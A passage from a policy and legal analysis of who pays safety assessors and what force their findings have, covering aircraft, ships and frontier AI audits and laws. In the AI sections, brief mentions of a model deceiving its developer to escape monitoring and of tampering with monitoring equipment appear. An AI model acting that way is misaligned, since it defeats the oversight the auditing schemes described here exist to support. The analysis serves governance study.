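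### Aircraft: findings by the manufacturer's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but has long let private individuals and companies make many of the underlying findings. Boeing holds an organization designation authorization, which allows selected employees, called unit members, to act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. If a unit member with the right authority finds that a part meets a safety rule, the FAA can rely on that finding without examining the part.

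Federal law lets the FAA rescind a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. The FAA can also reconsider an individual finding, on its own initiative or at an affected person's request, and must change the finding if it was unreasonable or unwarranted. A recognized organization that certifies ships for a flag state is in a similar position, except that it is separate from the shipyard.

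The FAA can correct a finding only if it knows the finding needs correcting, and on the Boeing 737 MAX it often did not know. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low-speed flight. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that separate groups in the FAA had received fragments of information about the software, which made it hard for the agency to recognize the combined effect of the changes.

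The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members, the employees who made findings for the FAA. In September 2020 the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the unit members who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure from the company and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the errors on MCAS.

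Keeping every finding inside the FAA might not have solved the problem, because managers can also overrule publicly paid assessors for reasons that have little to do with safety. The committee's staff also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected. In one case, the specialists wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine.

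Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020 and restricted delegation without ending it. On large aircraft, the FAA may not delegate findings on systems whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. This addresses a central mistake on the 737 MAX, Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an MCAS failure. The same rule would suit the *Petrel*, whose safety case assumes that a master ashore can take over in time.

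The law also requires the FAA to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft and their main components, and to assign its own staff to advise unit members. Managers who interfere with unit members' work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose certain safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

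These changes have not removed the employer's influence. An expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit to reduce opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salary decisions and the ranking of employees for furlough.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply.

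The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. It renewed the company's authorization for three years from June 2025, though it can withdraw it sooner. The FAA has been more cautious about the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In late September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

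Alternating in this way lets the FAA regularly compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff. If its inspectors found more faults on similar aircraft, the FAA would have reason to take the work back. A flag state could do something similar by surveying every second crewless ship itself, once it had enough of them for a meaningful comparison.

### Drones in Britain

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses outside firms, called Recognised Assessment Entities, for drone assessments. The CAA decides which firms to recognize and can withdraw recognition if a firm's work is poor, but applicants choose and pay the firm. Some firms test remote pilots and issue certificates of competence under authority delegated by the CAA.

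The CAA still decides whether to certify the drones themselves. In April 2025 it adopted a new method of assessing the risk of drone operations that need specific permission. A manufacturer can hire an entity recognized for flightworthiness to check the drone's design against requirements that become stricter as the risk of the operation increases. The entity reports its findings to the CAA, which is not legally bound by them, although the CAA has little reason to use outside assessors if it intends to repeat all their work.

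The division makes sense because pilot tests are easier to check than assessments of drone safety. An examiner can watch a pilot fly a set exercise, and a second examiner can repeat the test. Deciding whether a new drone is safe enough to fly over people takes more judgment, and a wrong decision may affect every operator who buys that model.

A drone manufacturer, like the *Petrel*'s software supplier, may be a much more valuable client to an assessor than a single operator. The CAA's power to withdraw recognition offsets this only if the CAA checks enough reports to notice lenient ones.

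### The arrangements compared

The table treats railway changes separately according to whether they need authorization, because the assessor's report has a different effect in each case.

| System | Who pays the assessor | Force of the finding | Who can overrule it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU railways, change needs no authorization | Company | Advisory | Company | Any that it can justify and document |
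| EU railways, change needs authorization | Company | Presumptive, through the company's declaration | National safety authority, by asking for more checks | A substantial safety risk that it can demonstrate |
| Automated vehicles under EU type approval | Manufacturer | Advisory | Approval authority | The system does not meet the technical requirements |
| Automated vehicles in the US | No assessment required; AV STEP left the assessor's appointment to the applicant | None; AV STEP would have made it advisory | NHTSA, under AV STEP | Its own view of the whole application |
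| Automated vehicles in Britain | Not settled in the Act | Advisory, if there is an assessor | Secretary of State | Not satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
| Aircraft in the US | Manufacturer, as salary | Delegated | FAA | The finding is unreasonable or unwarranted; the FAA can end the delegation for any reason it considers appropriate |
| Drone flightworthiness in Britain | Applicant | Advisory | CAA | Not satisfied that the drone meets the requirements |

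## Can an assessor be held liable for a wrong finding?

An assessor can be liable for a wrong finding, but the risk depends heavily on the country and on how poorly the assessor did the work. British and American courts rejected large claims against two classification societies. French and Italian courts have ordered a third society to pay, most recently in September 2026.

In the payoff model, liability can make up much of L, the cost to the assessor of a false pass, so it counteracts the fear of losing a client. Liability also affects the debate over how much force a finding has. Judges have had to decide whether a society that certifies a ship for a flag state exercises public power or sells a private service. If it exercises public power, it may share the state's immunity from foreign courts.

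The *Petrel*'s owner could sue its assessor under their contract. The crews of the fishing boats have no contract with the assessor, so they would usually have to show that it owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.

### The *Nicholas H*

In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a bulk carrier on its way from South America to Italy, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for ClassNK recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and dry-docking the ship. After the owners objected, the surveyor changed his recommendation and let the ship sail after temporary repairs. The welds cracked a day later, and within a week the ship sank, without loss of life.

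The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but the law limits a shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage, and the shipowners paid only about $500,000. The cargo owners sued ClassNK for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the claim by four votes to one. The judges assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the loss, but held that ClassNK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

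Under English law, a duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship, and a result that is "fair, just and reasonable". The claim failed on fairness. Lord Steyn, who wrote for the majority, pointed out that shipowners and cargo owners had already divided the risk by contract and insured themselves against it. He reasoned that if classification societies had to pay, they would pass the cost to shipowners, undoing the limit on shipowners' liability. He also thought that societies, which had no such limit, might become more defensive and even refuse to survey "the very vessels which most urgently require independent examination".

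Lord Lloyd, who dissented, replied that nobody had produced evidence on the cost of insurance, and that competition might prevent societies from passing it on. His view of the facts is persuasive. The surveyor knew that the ship was fully loaded and that the cargo would be lost if it sank. The surveyor also gave way to an owner who didn't want to pay for repairs, and liability could counteract that kind of pressure.

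The ruling might protect the *Petrel*'s assessor less well if a fisherman died, because fishermen have no contract with the shipowner that divides the risk. Lord Steyn also relied on ClassNK's status as a nonprofit that works for public safety, which a commercial engineering firm could not easily claim. But his concern that assessors would avoid risky ships applies to any assessor.

### The *Prestige*

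The tanker *Prestige* suffered a structural failure in November 2002 and sank 140 miles off Spain, releasing large quantities of oil. ABS had classed the ship throughout its 26 years, and Spain sued it in New York. Spain argued that coastal countries rely on classification societies because they can't inspect every passing ship. It conceded that the societies should be exempt from liability for ordinary negligence, and claimed only that ABS had been reckless.

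Some of the undisputed facts show that the results of a society's commercial services may not reach its surveyors. An ABS subsidiary sold owners a computer analysis that predicted where a ship's structure would weaken. The owners of the *Prestige* never bought it. The subsidiary had analyzed two tankers built to essentially the same plans, but ABS didn't pass the results to the surveyors who examined the *Prestige*. In 2000 ABS proposed that the leading societies make this kind of analysis compulsory. The others didn't agree in time, and ABS didn't adopt the rule alone.

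In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for ABS because Spain had too little evidence of recklessness. The trial court had held that ABS owed Spain no duty, even to avoid recklessness, and the appeals court left that question open. Spain had cited a fax in which the ship's master allegedly warned ABS of serious problems three months before the sinking. Block (2012), in *Legal Lookout*, a law firm's newsletter, explains that ignoring the fax could at most have been negligence. He adds that surveyors don't guarantee their findings "to the world at large".

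Under that approach, an assessor could carelessly overlook a warning about the *Petrel* and not be liable to outsiders. But the appeal court did not decide the point about negligence, because Spain had conceded it.

### The *Erika*

Less than a month later, France's highest court reached the opposite result in a case over another oil spill. RINA, an Italian society, had classed the tanker *Erika*, which sank off Brittany in December 1999. The trial court found that RINA had renewed the ship's class certificate after an inspection that fell short of professional standards.

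In September 2012 France's Cour de cassation upheld both RINA's criminal conviction for pollution and its liability for damages. An international convention on oil pollution directs claims to the shipowner and protects others involved with the ship unless they were reckless, and the court held that RINA had been. The French and American rulings therefore differ partly because the evidence differed, and they don't show that French courts would make a classification society pay for every careless survey.

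### Does a certifier share the flag state's immunity?

RINA was also the classification society for the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry under Panama's flag that sank in the Red Sea in February 2006. More than 1,000 people died. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, where it has its headquarters. RINA replied that it had certified the ship on Panama's behalf and that Italian courts could not judge acts of the Panamanian state. It made this claim even though the ship's owners had chosen and paid RINA, according to IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020).

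According to the Italian Supreme Court of Cassation (2020), the Genoa court had accepted part of the argument in 2012. It decided that RINA had immunity for its work as Panama's recognized organization, but not for work done before the ship took the Panamanian flag. Under that ruling, an owner's choice of register could have determined whether victims could sue the surveyor in Italy.

In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely rejected RINA's argument. It found no sign that RINA had used powers beyond those that ordinary law gives private parties. RINA had worked for a fee under a commercial contract with the shipowner, and had only checked whether the ship met requirements that Panama chose and interpreted. The court reasoned that if a classification society withdraws a certificate, the ship can't sail because the law imposes that penalty, not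 because the society has any decision-making power of its own. It left the Genoa court to make the final check of the facts.

This account fits a surveyor measuring steel plates better than one judging whether the *Petrel* turns in a "timely" way. A society that certifies crewless ships could argue that it exercises real discretion, but that would probably not be enough. The court's test concerns special legal powers, and private consultants also use their judgment. The society would have a stronger case if the flag state had let it decide what the ship must achieve.

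The *Petrel*'s current assessor can hardly claim immunity, since its finding is only advisory. It has a better defense on causation, because it can argue that the flag state decided to let the ship sail. A society that had signed the certificate would find that harder to argue.

### The Genoa ruling of 2026

In September 2026 the Genoa court ordered RINA to pay more than €60 million to about 700 relatives of victims of the Al Salam Boccaccio '98 ferry disaster, according to inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026). Water used to fight a fire on the car deck made the ferry lean to starboard, and the captain filled the port ballast tanks to bring it upright. On most ships, excess water from those tanks goes overboard, but on this one the vents emptied onto the car deck. The ferry flooded and capsized.

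The judge found that RINA had never properly highlighted the unusual vents in the ship's documents or made sure the crew knew about them. The emergency manual lacked basic instructions for a leaning ship, and the documents on board were in Italian, which the Egyptian crew could not read. RINA argued that the captain's conduct was so exceptional that it broke the link between any fault of RINA's and the sinking. The judge replied that RINA's omissions had caused the captain's mistake, and called its negligence the main cause of the disaster. Even the claimants' side had described the court experts' finding as "contributory negligence" in a press release, *Al Salam Boccaccio 98 2006 Sinking* (2024).

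This reasoning could matter for crewless ships. If the *Petrel*'s assessor did not check what the master ashore sees on the screen when the software performs poorly, but still accepted that the master could take over in time, the assessor could not easily blame the master for reacting too late.

RINA strongly disagrees with the ruling. It says two technical inquiries (one by Panama, the flag state) and various criminal and administrative proceedings traced the sinking to the owner and captain without holding RINA responsible. Panama's inquiry deserves some caution. SOLAS makes a flag state guarantee the work of its recognized organizations, so a finding against RINA would have reflected badly on Panama too. But the Genoa ruling is a first-instance decision and may not be final.

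The amount also depended on where the relatives could sue. Puente de Mando's *RINA Ordered to Pay Over €60 Million for 1,071 Deaths* (2026) reports that families who had received nothing before got €100,000 to €150,000 each, about ten times the sums set in Egypt. RINA had tried and failed to move the case to Panama. The families' lawyers had asked for €300 million.

An assessor may also have to pay for other people's faults. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the relatives based their claim partly on Article 2055 of the Italian Civil Code. Under that article, each party that shares the blame for a loss is liable to the victim for all of it, and can then seek the others' shares from them. This rule matters most when the shipowner has no money left.

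### When a certifier has grounds for suspicion

The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system and announced its inspections in advance. A German patient argued that surprise inspections or a look at the purchase records would have exposed the fraud.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier of medical devices has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to fulfill its obligations. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's federal court then dismissed the patient's claim, while appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris held the certifier TÜV Rheinland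 liable in 2021.

In a few simulations, the *Petrel* avoided one fishing boat only to come close to another, so its assessor already has grounds for suspicion. If the same rule applied to ships, the assessor would have to investigate the problem before clearing the ship. But an assessor that never simulated several boats at once would have no evidence to act on, so the rule could reward a superficial assessment unless the law also required a minimum amount of testing.

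### Disclaimers and caps

Assessors can limit some of this exposure in advance. DNV, then called DNV GL, studied autonomous ships for the EU's maritime safety agency. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020) states at the front that "No third party may rely on its contents" and that DNV GL has no duty of care toward any third party. Yet DNV GL wrote the report to inform EU member states, the European Commission and possibly IMO, though its customer was the agency. The agency also says it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the data.

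Such a disclaimer is reasonable for a general study, since the researchers weren't clearing any particular ship. The same disclaimer on a verification report would be more troubling, because the flag state would be a third party whenever the shipowner was the client. The state could approve the *Petrel* based partly on a report it had no right to rely on.

A disclaimer is likely to work better against an official who read it than against a fisherman who never saw the report. The risks described in the report are also still known, despite the disclaimer. Øie and colleagues warn, for example, that an alarm may come too late because someone defined the system's limits incorrectly. A court might ask why a later assessor had not checked for that.

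Recognized organizations can also limit what they owe the flag state. The table compares what a state could recover from its organization under the 2019 draft model agreement and under the EU's Directive 2009/15, once a court has made the state pay for the organization's fault.

| The organization's fault | Draft model agreement | Directive 2009/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Willful act or gross negligence | Up to a limit the two sides agree | The full share of the loss that the court attributes to the organization |
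| Lesser fault, death or injury | No right to compensation in the liability clause | May be capped, but at no less than €4 million |
| Lesser fault, damage to property | No right to compensation in the liability clause | May be capped, but at no less than €2 million |

Under the draft, the flag state would therefore bear the cost of ordinary carelessness in a survey. Neither text caps what victims may claim directly from the organization. The relatives in Genoa sued RINA rather than Panama, and their award was at least 15 times the lowest cap that the directive allows for deaths.

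IMO's draft also lets organizations put their usual liability limits in contracts with shipowners, and requires the organizations to carry liability insurance. Another clause would give the organizations every legal defense that the flag state's own surveyors would have. The sponsors call this fair because the organizations do work that the state would otherwise do itself. But if the state's surveyors were immune from lawsuits, the clause would seem to pass that immunity to a private company. EU legislators, by contrast, wrote in a recital to the directive that only states can invoke immunity and that they cannot delegate it. The Court of Justice of the European Union quoted that recital against RINA.

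### Safety standards in court

The legal debate about autonomous vehicles has focused on manufacturers. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, expects that injured people will sue manufacturers after most crashes, and that judges and jurors will struggle to decide whether the software was at fault. He proposes that courts treat compliance with private safety standards as a partial defense, and noncompliance as evidence of carelessness. One objection is that industry members dominate the committees that write the standards. Marchant, who chairs such a committee, replies that academics, officials and nonprofit groups often take part too.

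If courts adopted his proposal, an independent finding that a company met a standard such as UL 4600 would become more valuable. Companies would have more reason to commission assessments, but also to look for a lenient assessor. Courts might use the same standards to judge assessors. It would then be easier to show that an assessor had skipped a required check than that it had misjudged when a ship should turn.

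### More liability or less?

The first argument for more liability is that victims can otherwise be left with most of their loss. The cargo owners on the *Nicholas H* recovered about a twelfth of theirs from the shipowners, and nobody had to pay the rest. Liability also gives the assessor a reason to resist its client. In the payoff example, the firm refused to clear a slightly unsafe ship once L exceeded $50 million, and the Genoa award is larger than that.

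However, that award came 20 years after the sinking. A firm that discounts future costs at 5 percent a year would value €60 million due in 20 years at about €23 million. Insurance weakens the effect further. If an insurer covered 90 percent of the original $20 million loss in the example, the expected cost of clearing the ship would fall from $400,000 to $40,000. The insurer could charge careless assessors more, but it has few claims involving crewless ships from which to identify them.

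Lord Steyn's concern about refusals is serious for new technology. An assessor can lose a lot of money by clearing a crewless ship that later sinks a fishing boat, but it is unlikely to pay damages for being too cautious. According to the House of Lords, shipowners had apparently never won a claim against a society over the survey of a damaged ship. Large firms with the most to lose might decline the work. The *Petrel*'s owner would then have to hire one of the remaining firms, perhaps one with too few assets to pay a large award.

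Liability does not appear to have driven the established classification societies out of the market. RINA lost the *Erika* case in 2012 and continued to class ships. But RINA is a large organization with many other clients, so its survival doesn't show what a small firm that assesses navigation software would do.

Liability might also make reports less useful. An assessor worried about lawsuits could write only that it had found no evidence of danger in the scenarios the company supplied. Such vague wording would be legally safer if courts penalized every prediction that proved wrong. But the Genoa judge faulted RINA mainly for failing to point out hazards, and under that approach the *Petrel*'s assessor would be legally safer if it described the late turns clearly.

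A legislature could answer one of Lord Steyn's objections by capping assessors' liability, as the law already does for shipowners. For the *Petrel*, a cap might make little difference. If a collision killed five fishermen and each left one family, damages at the top Genoa rate would come to €750,000, far below even the lowest cap for deaths in the EU directive. The Genoa award was large because the ferry carried about 1,400 people. Damages for a few deaths would not outweigh the $2 million in future business that the assessor stands to lose in the payoff example, especially when the assessor is unlikely to have to pay them.

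## Who assesses advanced AI models, and what force do the findings have?

In the United States and the EU, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without a license, so an outside report on the model may never reach an official with a decision to make. The *Petrel*'s flag state, by contrast, must decide whether to let the ship sail.

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model two weeks before its release and finds that it can break into widely used business software without human help, even with its safeguards on. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and wants to release the model on schedule. What happens next depends on the evaluator's contract, the developer's own safety policy and where the developer does business.

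### What evaluators need from developers

Before release, evaluators can get a model only from its developer. After release, anyone can test the public product, but usually not a version without safeguards, which would show what the model could do if the safeguards failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test models early, mostly through an API, which lets software send questions to a model and receive its answers but doesn't let an evaluator inspect the model's internal workings.

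Evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI developers, though some limit how much they take from developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, states in *We are committed to transparency* that for-profit AI developers may provide at most 10 percent of its total revenue, and that where practical it charges them market rates so that donors don't subsidize them. Epoch AI, a research group, has a looser arrangement. According to *Our funding*, most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google, and with the British government.

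An evaluator that takes no money still needs access to the next model, so a cap on revenue doesn't remove the pressure. For such an evaluator, V in the payoff model would be the value of that access. Without access, an evaluator may have nothing new to publish and may find it harder to attract donors and staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger their relationship with the developer.

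Contracts can also keep a finding from the public. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate them privately, and the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Some system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, don't name the evaluators. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release.

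In December 2025 several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers these contracts. It calls for disclosure of who did the evaluation, what access they had, any limits on publication and any financial dependence on the developer. If the contract in the example let the developer block publication, readers would at least learn about that restriction.

### State-funded testers

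The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on fees from developers. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. They estimate that METR, one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators, has 21 to 50 employees, and that Apollo Research, which specializes in testing AI models for deception, has 15 to 20.

The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. An advisory finding can therefore have an effect, at least when the developer agrees there is a problem and can fix it without much delay. This record is less informative about cases like the example, where the developer disputes the finding and a fix would delay the launch.

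Although the institute is publicly funded, it still depends on developers for access to their models. Developers take part voluntarily, so a company that disliked one report could offer less access the next time. The institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do, but the amount is still limited.

### AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is an American nonprofit that wants every developer of the most capable models to undergo outside audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced it on January 15, 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI is mainly a think tank that works on standards, tools and policy. It plans a few pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large audit firm.

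In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists AVERI's funders as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company, Sympatico Ventures, two individual donors, and several current and former employees of leading AI companies. None of the current employees are executives, and no donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered API credits, which pay for use of their models. AVERI accepts such credits but no cash from developers of frontier models, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI* (2026).

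This policy protects AVERI from losing a large corporate client. Some weaker ties remain, since credits are worth money to an organization that tests models, and employees who donate may own shares in their companies. Two other funders have a stake in whether auditing spreads. The AI Underwriting Company works on insurance for AI risks and has proposed an underwriting standard that takes account of audits. Fathom was the source of a California bill on independent verifiers, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*. A stake in more auditing is different from a stake in lenient audits, but it is a reason to check AVERI's claims about how much auditing the world needs.

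### What a frontier AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* is AVERI's main proposal, written with researchers from more than two dozen other organizations. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. An auditor would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare the developer's systems and practices with the developer's own policies, the law and good industry practice.

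The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions about safety, whereas most evaluations so far have tested individual models.

Brundage and colleagues want this wider scope because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a more dangerous model that only its own staff use. It may also change the chatbot after the test without changing the underlying model, such as by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter. Or it may guard the public product well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, where a thief could copy them and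 run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested.

The confidence an audit deserves depends on how deeply the auditor looked. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives rough cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, and some internal information about it | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
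| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; tests with safeguards removed, internal safety documents, samples of training records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
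| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Published in January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if large investments began soon. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of its authors work at METR, so this is partly a judgment on their own employer's work.

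An AAL-1 audit might have found the break-in ability in the example, because this level can detect dangerous skills that appear under standard tests. But the auditor would have missed the ability if it had appeared only in a version that the developer did not disclose, because an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

### Independence and payment in the proposal

Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules much like those for other assessors, covering fees, financial ties, consulting and dependence on one client. Staff would also have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favorable auditor.

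Some of these rules are hard to apply in a small industry. Accountants often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17 percent from each. The paper suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit. Auditors could also stay below the usual limit by taking on other kinds of clients.

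Another problem is that many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Under the proposal, lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the company they audit, but other experts on the team could if they disclosed it. A recent employee might also work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. Because a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest who does the real work, the proposal suggests making lead auditors sign their findings.

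*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that making the auditor's fee independent of the findings is not enough. It lists insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies and businesses that use the models as alternatives to payment by the audited company, but it doesn't choose among them. It calls for progress by the end of 2026. The paper requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3) and above. Independence rules are lightest at AAL-1, where the auditor relies most on what the company tells it. This keeps the first audits cheap and easy to arrange, but the audits with the weakest evidence also have the weakest protection against bias.

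An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, would check the quality of audits. It could accredit auditors, fine them or revoke their credentials. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could sell or rely on AI audits. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models, UL Solutions sells testing and certification, and the AI Underwriting Company could use audits to price insurance. The paper states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. The argument that companies shouldn't check their own work is sound regardless of who makes it, and the paper criticizes the payment model that many auditors would find most profitable.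 The authors' interests matter more for questions such as how many audits to require and whether private firms or governments should do them.

On that last question, they prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that giving governments both jobs would concentrate too much power. The UK institute's size and record are evidence that at least one government can recruit capable testers, but few others have built anything comparable.

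An auditor under this proposal could not stop the launch in the example. The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full report, regulators would receive it in some cases, and the public would see a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The proposal is meant to lead insurers, customers and government buyers to put pressure on the company, but legislation would be needed to make the findings binding.

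### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, which serve particular purposes such as screening job applicants. Most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Others need a notified body to do it, as train makers do. These include developers of AI for products that already require a notified body, such as many medical devices, and developers of some biometric systems who haven't fully applied the EU's harmonized standards.

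The developer usually chooses and pays the notified body, but can't lawfully sell the system without the body's certificate, so a refusal binds the developer in practice. The body must also tell other notified bodies about a refusal, which makes it harder for the developer to shop around for an assessor than it is for the *Petrel*'s owner.

A favorable finding doesn't bind the regulators. National authorities can order changes to a high-risk system, or have it withdrawn, even if it complies with the Act, if they find that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. EU railway authorities have less freedom because of the presumption in the company's favor.

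Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The model in the example wouldn't need a certificate, because the Act doesn't require one for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Brundage and colleagues explain that the Code commits its signatories to independent outside evaluation, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and by January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

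Signatories report on their models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The break-in finding would therefore probably reach a regulator. The public might see only a summary, and only if publishing it helped to assess or reduce the risk.

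The Code does not oblige the developer to accept the evaluator's conclusion, so a finding is advisory. However, it can go to the Commission, which can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. American state laws mostly lack this combination of advisory findings and an authority with the power to act on them.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company approaches "using third parties" to assess those risks. When the company releases a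 new frontier model, it must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The enacted law doesn't require an outside evaluation. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required developers to undergo annual audits starting in 2030, which would have given the small auditing industry time to grow.

If the evaluator in the example had worked on the risk assessment the framework calls for, the developer would have to publish a summary of the results by the day of release. It could redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. If the developer had commissioned the test separately, it could argue that the duty to summarize results didn't apply.

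The report also doesn't have to go to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a dangerous ability that has harmed nobody is generally not an incident. The definition does include a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception encourages developers to run such tests, since a bad result doesn't trigger a report, but the state may not hear about some of the most useful warnings.

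Developers do send the office summaries of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries could include the break-in finding if the developer treated it as part of its assessment of that risk.

Whether the developer must act depends on its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model with this ability, the release would break the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called the model harmless after reading the report would have a harder time using that exception, so even an unpublished finding could matter in court.

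The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for a dispute like the one in the example, since officials who never see the evaluator's report have little reason to question the developer's summary.

### New York and Illinois

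New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final act drops the outside audits that earlier drafts required, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

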